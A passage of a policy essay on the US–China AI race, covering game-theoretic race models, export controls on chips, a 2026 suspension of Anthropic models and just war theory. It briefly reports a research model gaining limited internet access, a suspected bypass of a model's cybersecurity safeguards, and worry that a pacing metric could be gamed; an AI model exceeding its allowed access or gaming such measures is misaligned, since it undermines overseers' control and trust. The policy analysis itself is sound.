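The two sides are equals in the models so far, but the entente strategy aims to make them unequal. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one state to be ahead. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

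When the two rivals are nearly level, both tend to race, which supports Amodei's worry about a close contest. When one is well ahead, pausing may be rational for the leader, but the follower may then see a small chance of overtaking it by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". A long lead can therefore make the leader more cautious but the follower more reckless, and a follower's runaway system would kill the leader's citizens too. This danger passes only if the follower is too far behind to have any hope of overtaking, or fears a catastrophe enough to pause as well.

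Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. So what a leader plans to do if it wins can affect the risk. Rivals have more reason to gamble if a coalition promises to contain and outcompete them, and less if it credibly promises to respect their sovereignty and share the benefits, as in Forethought's plan for a joint project.

They admit that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium now, though they expect more as people come to see AI as more dangerous. In one poll they cite, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But such polls are weak evidence of what the leaders of either country believe. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises the work, leaves open whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today. The model compares a race with a complete halt, so we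 can't learn much from it about a country that slows down without stopping.

### A suicide race?

In *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 essay against the entente strategy, Tegmark argues that AI competition is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He believes this because he thinks we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He expects that if the West pursues the entente, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners.

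Tegmark proposes that countries develop "tool AI", meaning controllable systems built for specific goals such as finding drugs or driving cars, as fast as they can. Each country would adopt safety standards for its own benefit, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers of AGI would have to show that the chance of losing control was tiny, just as nuclear operators must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. Once the United States and China had such rules, they would share an interest in pressing other countries to adopt them. In Tegmark's view, neither government has to trust the other at the start, because each would be protecting itself from its own companies.

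If Tegmark is right about control, it hardly matters who leads, since neither Washington nor Beijing would be in charge for long. But much of his argument depends on that premise, and Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, thinks careful developers can probably manage it. Tegmark also reads Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly" as a call to race to AGI, whereas Amodei has since presented chip controls as a way to avoid going faster. Tool AI has also become harder to separate from AGI, because companies now use the same general-purpose agents for many of the tasks Tegmark had in mind for tool AI.

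One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought the real disagreement was about which danger is greater. He suspected that Amodei would put the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acted to prevent it, far above his estimate of the chance of doom. This is a guess about Amodei's views, but it would explain why two people who both fear losing control of AI recommend such different policies.

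The dispute has also divided effective altruists. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a writer discusses a later post by Tegmark and laments that most of the movement's money and influence backs a race to superintelligence done "safely". The writer no longer identifies as an effective altruist for that reason.

### Whether a lead would last

Aschenbrenner, who calls his outlook "AGI realism", holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Some effective altruists object that American dominance might be neither stable nor enough to enforce safety. According to power transition theory, great wars are most likely when a rising state challenges a dominant one, so pursuing supremacy could help cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Scholars dispute the theory and disagree about whether the world is safest with one great power, two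 or several. Amodei takes a side in that argument by preferring a world in which only democracies have powerful AI.

The United States had no serious rival in 1998, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. Keeping every other country from building dangerous AI could require much more control than stopping those tests would have. If trade, aid and diplomacy failed, the leading country might have to threaten war repeatedly, and those threats would themselves risk catastrophe.

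Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, points out that the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents. He separates four claims that are often conflated: that some possible AI would give a state a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough, and that trying is its best option even after rivals react. One could accept the first three and reject the fourth. If the third is false, the two sides could take on the added risk and still end up in something like the Cold War, heavily armed and unable to win.

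None of this shows that a balance of power would be safer. The Cold War was one, and it came close to nuclear war more than once. Other countries might also accept common rules without threats if one side had a large lead, as Amodei hopes. The objection is strongest against a plan that needs permanent supremacy, and weaker against one that needs a lead of only a year or two for safety work.

### An illustrative calculation

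How much extra risk a democratic lead would be worth depends on other judgements, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let a future led by democracies be worth 1, a future led by an autocracy *r*, and a catastrophe 0. Without a special effort, there is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if that is avoided, democracies have a 70 per cent chance of leading. A push for advantage raises that chance to 85 per cent but adds *x* to the risk of catastrophe.

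The expected value without the push is 0.90 × (0.70 + 0.30*r*). With the push it is (0.90 − *x*) × (0.85 + 0.15*r*). The two are equal when

*x* = 0.90 × 0.15(1 − *r*) / (0.85 + 0.15*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, meaning that an autocratic future is half as good, the world without the push is worth 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765. The push raises the second factor to 0.925. It would then do more harm than good only if it lowered the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90 per cent to below 82.7 per cent (0.765 / 0.925), a drop of more than 7.3 points.

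| Value of an autocratic-led future (*r*) | Most extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4 points |
| 0.5 | 7.3 points |
| 0 | 15.9 points |
| −0.5 | 26.1 points |

People who agree about a policy's effects could still disagree about whether to adopt it. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be only slightly worse for most of humanity should tolerate very little extra risk, but someone who fears that an autocracy would make its rule permanent might accept a lot.

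A negative *r* means that an autocratic future would be worse than extinction. The push then looks good even if it is very dangerous, partly because a catastrophe would prevent that future. If *r* is below about −2.3, the world without the push has a negative expected value, so by the formula, extinction would be better than leaving things as they are. Anyone whose case for a lead depends on such a value of *r* should have very good evidence for it, because most people living under today's autocracies would rather be alive.

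How much the push raises the chance of a democratic lead matters just as much. If it raised that chance only from 70 to 72 per cent, it would justify up to about 1 percentage point of added risk when *r* is 0.5.

The push to lead might also reduce the risk, in which case *x* is negative and there is no trade-off. This could happen if the leader used its lead to work on safety, or if democracies were already more careful, as Anthropic believes American laboratories are. If the risk were 8 per cent under a democratic lead and 15 per cent under an autocratic one, the increased chance of a democratic lead would lower the total risk by about one percentage point.

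Now suppose that a safety agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 without changing the odds of who leads, but that an attempt to reach one has only a 50 per cent chance of success. With *r* at 0.5, the attempt is worth 0.79 on average, so the push must be worth more than 0.79, rather than 0.765, to be the better choice. This lowers the most risk the push could add and still be justified from 7.3 points to 4.5. With *r* at 0.9, the attempt is worth 0.90, while the push is worth 0.89 even if it adds no risk.

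A country might seek both a lead and an agreement. Amodei and Aschenbrenner think a lead would give Washington the leverage to get an agreement with Beijing, while their critics think pursuing a lead would make Beijing less willing to sign one. We can't determine from the calculation which view is right.

### Is China racing?

Many arguments for speed assume that China will race whatever the United States does. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the idea of China being locked in a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would like less regulation. Mateusz reports a similar complaint, that the commission that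 recommended a new Manhattan Project cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

China's official policy mostly fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices, with a target of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices in key areas by 2027. A month earlier, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, but acknowledges that outsiders can't easily tell how much he meant by it.

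Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. In 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a moratorium cite this plan as one argument against it. China's best models are only some months behind the American ones, and its government could adopt the companies' goal at any time or run a secret project.

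China is competing hard in AI, and its government wants the country to lead the industry. There is much less evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence in order to dominate the world. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that it did not appear intent on doing so. They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it believed that losing a race would be fatal.

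This matters because American policy could still influence what China does. It may also mean that the United States would give up less by slowing down than it seems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down somewhat too. They might still close the gap, but more slowly than their current pace would suggest.

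### Has anyone used a lead to slow down?

The nuclear precedent is discouraging. American scientists began work on the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb. The United States did use its monopoly to propose international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused and the Americans went on building weapons.

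Two recent pauses at OpenAI show that a company in a close contest can stop when something alarms it. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google at the time and did not have a comfortable lead, but both pauses were short.

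The US government has not asked anyone to slow down. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Audits could reveal a reason to stop, but they don't limit how fast companies develop AI. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration has argued against regulation by citing the danger of losing ground to competitors. By Anthropic's estimate, America was already several months ahead in May 2026. If a lead of several months is not enough for the government to require some caution, supporters of a longer lead need to explain why 12 to 24 months would be.

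The companies have begun to discuss a common pace. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only when they can show adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

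A shared limit would address the problem in the first row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, because no company would fall behind by respecting it. But it would need a measure that companies can't cheat on, and Chinese laboratories would have to join or stay well behind. American law may also be an obstacle. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers have sued the companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could talk about safety.

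### Washington and Beijing

*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that, after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

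Neither government has accepted a limit on its own AI development, and an oral promise with no inspections gives a nervous rival little reassurance. Still, the autumn's meetings took place when the American lead was only a matter of months, which is modest evidence that talks can start without a long lead, though Anthropic thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. If one country's AI system accidentally attacked the other's computers, officials could use it to explain what had happened before anyone retaliated.

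A country can help its rivals prevent a catastrophe without first reaching an agreement with them. Rendall and colleagues recount that during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that finds a better way to control AI has a similar reason to share it with its rivals, because a system that escapes from a laboratory in Hangzhou would endanger people in Ohio. But some safety methods might also help a rival build more capable AI, so a government intent on keeping its lead would be tempted to keep them secret.

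## Export controls and limits on foreign access, judged by their effects on everyone

A leading country can withhold chips as well as safety methods. The United States has withheld its best AI chips from China since October 2022, and Amodei and Anthropic want stricter controls. The controls burden people who threaten nobody, including patients in Chengdu and engineers in the Netherlands. After four years, there is some evidence about whether the rest of the world benefits enough to justify those burdens.

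### Chips, machines and memory

American limits on AI chips use two measurements. Total processing performance is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, and memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move on and off it per second. Training a large model takes a lot of both, while running one often depends more on bandwidth. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explains how the controls fit together.

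In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. It also stops Chinese companies from ordering advanced AI chips from factories abroad, such as TSMC's in Taiwan. The companies must therefore rely on factories in China, which American and allied limits on chipmaking machines have held to a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for the A100.

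In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, to its export controls. This seems to have had a large effect on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in 2025, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. The controls also failed to stop TSMC from illicitly making nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

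### The H200 and the rules since

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. It sorted countries into tiers and put democracies such as India, Poland and Brazil in the middle one. Buyers in middle-tier countries could get the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without American permission. Anthropic asked for a lower limit, citing smugglers who had hidden processors in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. It also suggested letting countries with secure data centres buy more under agreements between governments. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the rule a "technocratic tour de force" but warned of collateral damage to allies and partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would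 not enforce the rule.

That December, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip previously approved for sale there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips went through the United States so that the government could collect its 25 per cent. Officials began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments in August.

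The trade was short-lived. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation products in the quarter that ended on October 25, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. At $24,000 each, the rough price Anthropic gives for the older H100, $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, whereas McGuire had modelled exports of three million in 2026.

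China itself kept the number down by refusing most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better American ones. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get a stronger one. But Beijing then refused most of the stronger chips too, which suggests that its earlier refusal was genuine.

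Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent the banned chips in data centres abroad. A new Commerce Department rule limits this, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly what 760 H200s provide. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

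Sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now also require licences. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the US government sees a higher than normal risk that chips sold to these countries will end up elsewhere. But the rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. A Brazilian company building a data centre in São Paulo therefore needs Washington's permission to buy the chips, while an American competitor in the same city may not need it.

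Congress wants to go further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
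- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

All three are in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

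### What the numbers measure

Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Anthropic also says that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Those two percentages match McGuire's. He reached his by assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, double his central estimate. On the central estimate, Huawei's share is under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. Neither set of figures measures how much compute China has, because both leave out other chipmakers, such as China's Cambricon and America's Google, and everything Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle from abroad.

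Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in controls that hold them back. McGuire doesn't sell AI models, but he states in the subtitle of his analysis that the controls should remain. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. The basic finding about Huawei still seems sound. McGuire estimates that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

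Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Huawei's output would suggest. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" in May 2026. The research group Epoch AI, which does not sell models, estimated at the start of the year that Chinese models had trailed the most advanced American models by an average of seven months since 2023.

McGuire reports that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with 11 times as much compute should be roughly 20 months ahead, while a seven-month lead corresponds to only about 2.3 times as much compute. Capability doesn't depend on compute alone, and Chinese laboratories also learn from the outputs of American models. But some of the discrepancy between the expected lead and the seven-month one comes from chips that the controls failed to stop. Prosecutors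 charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Anthropic, the *Financial Times* found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips.

The controls have limited the number of chips China can make or buy openly, and DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without them. The controls' effect on the gap might be several months or almost nothing.

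### Would safety rules use up the advantage?

In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander disputed a common argument against regulating American laboratories, that safety rules would let China win. He wrote that the burden of such rules is tiny compared with America's advantage in compute, and that selling chips to China would erode the lead far more.

The same conversion supports him. If safety rules used up 1 per cent of American compute, they would delay progress by less than three days. Even at 10 per cent, the delay would be about 27 days, out of a lead that the controls are supposed to extend to a year or more. The calculation doesn't cover rules that make a company wait, since a six-month test sets a company back six months however many chips it owns. But most proposed rules concern testing, security and disclosure, and companies can do much of that while they keep working.

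If a government restricts chips to gain time and then refuses modest safety rules because it has no time to spare, the controls harm people in other countries without giving them the promised safety. An American official who takes the safety argument seriously should want both the controls and the safety rules.

### A ledger of gains and losses

| Who is affected | What they might gain | What they might lose |
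|---|---|---|
| Most people in China | Weaker tools of repression | Some medical and economic progress |
| People whom Chinese surveillance targets | Delay in the most advanced monitoring | Access to outside tools that could help them |
| Third countries | Some protection from Chinese military power and hacking | Easy access to chips, and cheaper suppliers |
| Allied chip and equipment makers | Less competition from Chinese factories | Sales in China |
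| American AI companies | More chips and weaker rivals | Foreign customers who stop trusting them |
| Everyone | Time to make AI safer | Safety, if the controls make conflict or reckless development more likely |

The losses in China could be large because so many people live there. Suppose AI would raise Chinese incomes by 1 per cent, and the controls delay this by a year. China's economy produces about $19 trillion a year, so the delay would cost its people about $190 billion, or $135 each. If AI-designed treatments would also prevent 1 per cent of the roughly 11 million deaths in China each year, about 110,000 more people would die because of a year's delay.

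Those figures are invented to show the scale, and the true losses may be smaller. Chinese hospitals can run models that need few chips, and they can buy drugs that AI helped to design elsewhere if the makers will sell them. The controls also redirect chips more than they reduce the total number. McGuire says that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, and Nvidia's Colette Kress cited a backlog of orders to explain why losing sales would not reduce the company's revenue. If so, a chip that China can't buy still does some good elsewhere, and the world loses only the difference between that and the good it would have done in China. It probably does less good elsewhere, because an extra chip is worth more to people who have few than to companies that already own hundreds of thousands.

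Whether the controls help people under surveillance depends on who gets the chips that China still has. A government short of chips can supply its security services first and make hospitals and universities wait. Facial recognition also runs on much weaker hardware than the controls cover, and Anthropic itself describes how widely the police already use it in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live. The controls could delay more demanding systems, such as one that reads and interprets every citizen's messages all day, but they would not provide lasting protection.

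Part of what McGuire counts as a success of American export controls looks like a loss for third countries. He writes that the controls have largely kept China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, out of AI. He warns that if the United States relaxed them, China could offer developing countries cheaper, subsidised data centres. An African government might welcome that offer, even if it worried about what Beijing would want in return. The controls may also reduce investment in Malaysia and its neighbours, since much of their data-centre business came from Chinese customers.

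*European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of a Politico report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, describes Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backing Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, but lost profits matter far less than deaths, and its shareholders could probably absorb the loss. The complaint about sovereignty is more serious. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade chief, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". If Congress gives the Netherlands 150 days to comply, it treats a member of the democratic bloc much as critics fear the bloc would treat other countries.

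### The entry that could outweigh the rest

In October 2022, soon after the first controls, the researcher Stephen Clare asked on the EA Forum how they would affect existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or another permanent disaster for humanity. An impartial assessment of the controls depends heavily on the answer. If they changed the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected effect would be about 8 million lives, not counting future generations. That is some 70 times as many as in the invented example of delayed treatments.

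Supporters of export controls expect them to reduce the risk because scarce chips leave fewer developers near the frontier. Amodei also argues that controls can widen the American lead without American companies speeding up.

But a follower that expects to fall further behind may cut corners, as the model by Roussel and colleagues shows. Controls also push Chinese laboratories towards smuggled chips and rented data centres, which would make it harder for inspectors to see what they are training. Controls may also make a war over Taiwan more likely. While Chinese companies depended on TSMC, a war that destroyed its factories would have hurt China badly, but China has less to lose if it can buy less from those factories. Beijing has many other reasons to avoid a war, so the effect could be slight, but even a small increase in the chance of a war between nuclear powers could outweigh the benefit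 of a good deal of extra time for safety research.

Export controls and cooperation have coexisted, though critics often say that controls rule cooperation out. In 2026, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access the day Trump left for Asia, and he and Xi still discussed guardrails for AI on that trip. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades while negotiating treaties to limit nuclear weapons.

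The two aims do seem to be in some tension. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A government that wants an agreement may enforce its controls less strictly, and strict enforcement may make an agreement harder to reach. The two aims would support each other better if China could earn relief from the controls, as under Belfield's proposed chip agreement. At present, a Chinese laboratory cannot qualify to buy Blackwell chips by taking any safety measure.

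On balance, limits on the largest concentrations of chips probably reduce the risk a little, if the leader uses the extra time well. The evidence is too thin for much confidence in this, and it is weaker still for controls that reach far beyond the largest projects.

### Three weeks in June

On June 12, 2026, the US government went beyond controls on chips when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it had no choice but to switch the models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

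According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It did not dispute that governments should be able to stop dangerous releases, but in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

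Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had relaxed the controls. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

The order hardly looks like a policy for the democratic bloc. On paper, it treated a Canadian nurse and a Chinese intelligence officer alike, while an American criminal kept his access. If people could bypass the model's safeguards, nationality was a poor guide to who would misuse it. Hospitals in allied countries also need help finding flaws in their software before attackers do. Lutnick's standard for restoring access was American interests, and no ally had a vote on the order or on restoring access.

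The order is easier to defend as an emergency measure. Officials may have believed that the flaw was serious and used the legal power they had, which applies by nationality. Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, so the result was more impartial than the order itself, and everyone got whatever protection the suspension gave. Anthropic's weaker models stayed available throughout. If the danger was real, a short suspension for all users, with published reasons and a test for ending it, could have benefited people everywhere.

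The episode is still a warning to any country that might rely on American AI. The earlier example of an imagined Zambia showed why people might object to depending on servers that the US government can switch off. In June, the US government did something close to that to Britain, Japan and everyone else, then restored access when it was satisfied. Amodei's coalition offers its members shared access and mutual defence. After June, a careful government would want that promise in a treaty, and might keep an open Chinese model on its own computers in case the treaty failed. Such orders therefore work against the strategy they are meant to protect, because Anthropic's 2028 essay treats the spread of Chinese AI as a defeat.

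### Controls that outsiders could accept

The case for controls is strongest for equipment for armies and secret police, and for the huge clusters of chips that can train frontier models, because these pose the greatest danger to everyone. It is weakest for ordinary use by hospitals, universities and small companies. An impartialist should therefore prefer limits based on how much compute a user has and what they do with it, since nationality and the location of a company's headquarters are much cruder guides to the danger.

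Renting access to chips offers a way to separate the two. Once a chip is in China, its owner can use it for anything. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia can check who its customers are, limit how many chips each of them uses and cut off any who break the terms. Supervised remote access is therefore about the best arrangement available for someone who wants Chinese patients to benefit, provided the supervision works. The suspected diversions through Southeast Asia suggest that supervision has often failed.

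The November rule restricts this route above a low threshold. It allows about 760 H200s, which have less than 0.3 per cent of the computing power of xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre operating when McGuire wrote. All of a data centre's Chinese customers share the limit, so a video company could use up the allowance and leave none for a cancer laboratory. A higher limit applied to each customer separately, with inspections, would spare most civilian users. It shouldn't be too high, because DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on only about 2,000 chips. The government could instead keep the present limit and grant licences readily for medicine and basic science.

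Allies and affected countries should help write such rules, and a Brazilian company should not face a stricter test than an American one in the same city. Each control should also lapse unless the government can show that it still works. The OVERWATCH Act's ban on Blackwell chips lasts at least 18 months, but an impartialist would care more about limiting how long it can last.

China would also need a way to get the controls eased. The United States could publish the safety tests, inspections and limits on military use that a Chinese laboratory would have to accept to buy better chips, and apply the same tests and inspections to its own companies. China might refuse, particularly now that it prefers Huawei's chips to Nvidia's. The United States would lose little if it did, and the offer would still give people in China some reason to believe that the controls are meant to reduce danger rather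 than to keep them behind.

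## Military superiority and protections that stop at the border

Offering China better chips in return for safety measures would be hard to reconcile with the entente strategy's aim of military superiority. An impartial person who supports that aim has to count Russian, Chinese and Taiwanese lives the same as American ones.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan. He thinks that, at some level, democracies can answer autocratic threats only if they "match and outclass them militarily". He also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country whose AI was much weaker than its enemy's, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect a launch. An autocracy might also take over a country through surveillance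 and propaganda, so gradually that nuclear retaliation never made sense.

Successful deterrence benefits people on both sides. If military superiority deterred an invasion of Taiwan, for example, the island's 23 million people would keep their self-government, and the Chinese conscripts who would have died in the attempt would live.

A country with superior weapons may still choose not to defend others. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). American officials have used that wording for decades, so it need not signal a change. Still, Taiwan's safety would depend on a decision in Washington that Taiwan's people have no vote in.

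### Just cause, necessity and proportionality

Just war theory is a tradition of moral thought about when and how people may fight. A war needs a just cause, normally defence against an attack on oneself or others. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less harmful course would achieve the aim, and proportionate, meaning that the harm is not excessive compared with the good. These tests apply to wars rather than arsenals, but we can ask whether a coalition's intended uses of its arsenal would pass them.

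Defending Ukraine or Taiwan against invasion is a just cause on almost any view. Amodei also wants the coalition to limit autocracies' abuses of AI, and its intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Sending people uncensored news is not an act of war, but sabotaging a government's computers is closer to one. Most just war theorists would allow invading a country to protect its own people only if they faced something like mass killing, and would reject attacking a country merely because it had become strong enough to be dangerous.

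Military superiority may not be necessary for defence. An army invading Taiwan would have to cross more than a hundred kilometres of sea in ships that drones and missiles can sink. Taiwan needs enough of those weapons to make the invasion fail, but its friends don't need the ability to defeat China everywhere. Amodei argues, however, that a rough balance in AI would probably not last. If he is right, democracies have a reason to want a safe lead in AI research, but they would need a separate argument for building forces that could disarm China.

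Proportionality is where counting foreigners equally matters most. Suppose a coalition could repel an invasion in either of two ways, with these invented numbers of deaths:

| | Coalition soldiers | Foreign civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons with human operators | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Fully autonomous weapons | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

A patriot would choose the autonomous weapons, and so would a welfare maximiser who looked only at the totals. The philosopher Michael Walzer would object, because he holds that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. Impartiality in the sense of giving everyone equal weight therefore doesn't guarantee civilians the special protection that just war theory gives them.

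A full count would also include the invading soldiers. Many just war theorists discount their deaths because they are taking part in an unjust attack, but a welfare maximiser counts a conscript from Gansu the same as anyone else. If the autonomous weapons killed over 1,000 more conscripts than human operators would, the human operators would be the better choice by this count.

Military superiority could also lead democracies to fight more often. Voters have sometimes turned against wars because their own soldiers were dying, as Americans did over Vietnam. A president who could fight with drones alone would lose few voters that way, while the people being attacked would have no more protection than before. The case for superiority is therefore much stronger for a coalition that has bound itself to using it only for defense than for one that merely intends to use it that way.

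### Attacking before it is too late

A coalition with good intentions might still provoke the war it wanted to deter. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how this can happen even when both governments would rather avoid fighting. A state that expects to be overtaken may attack while it still has a chance, because it can't rely on its rival's promise to show restraint later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

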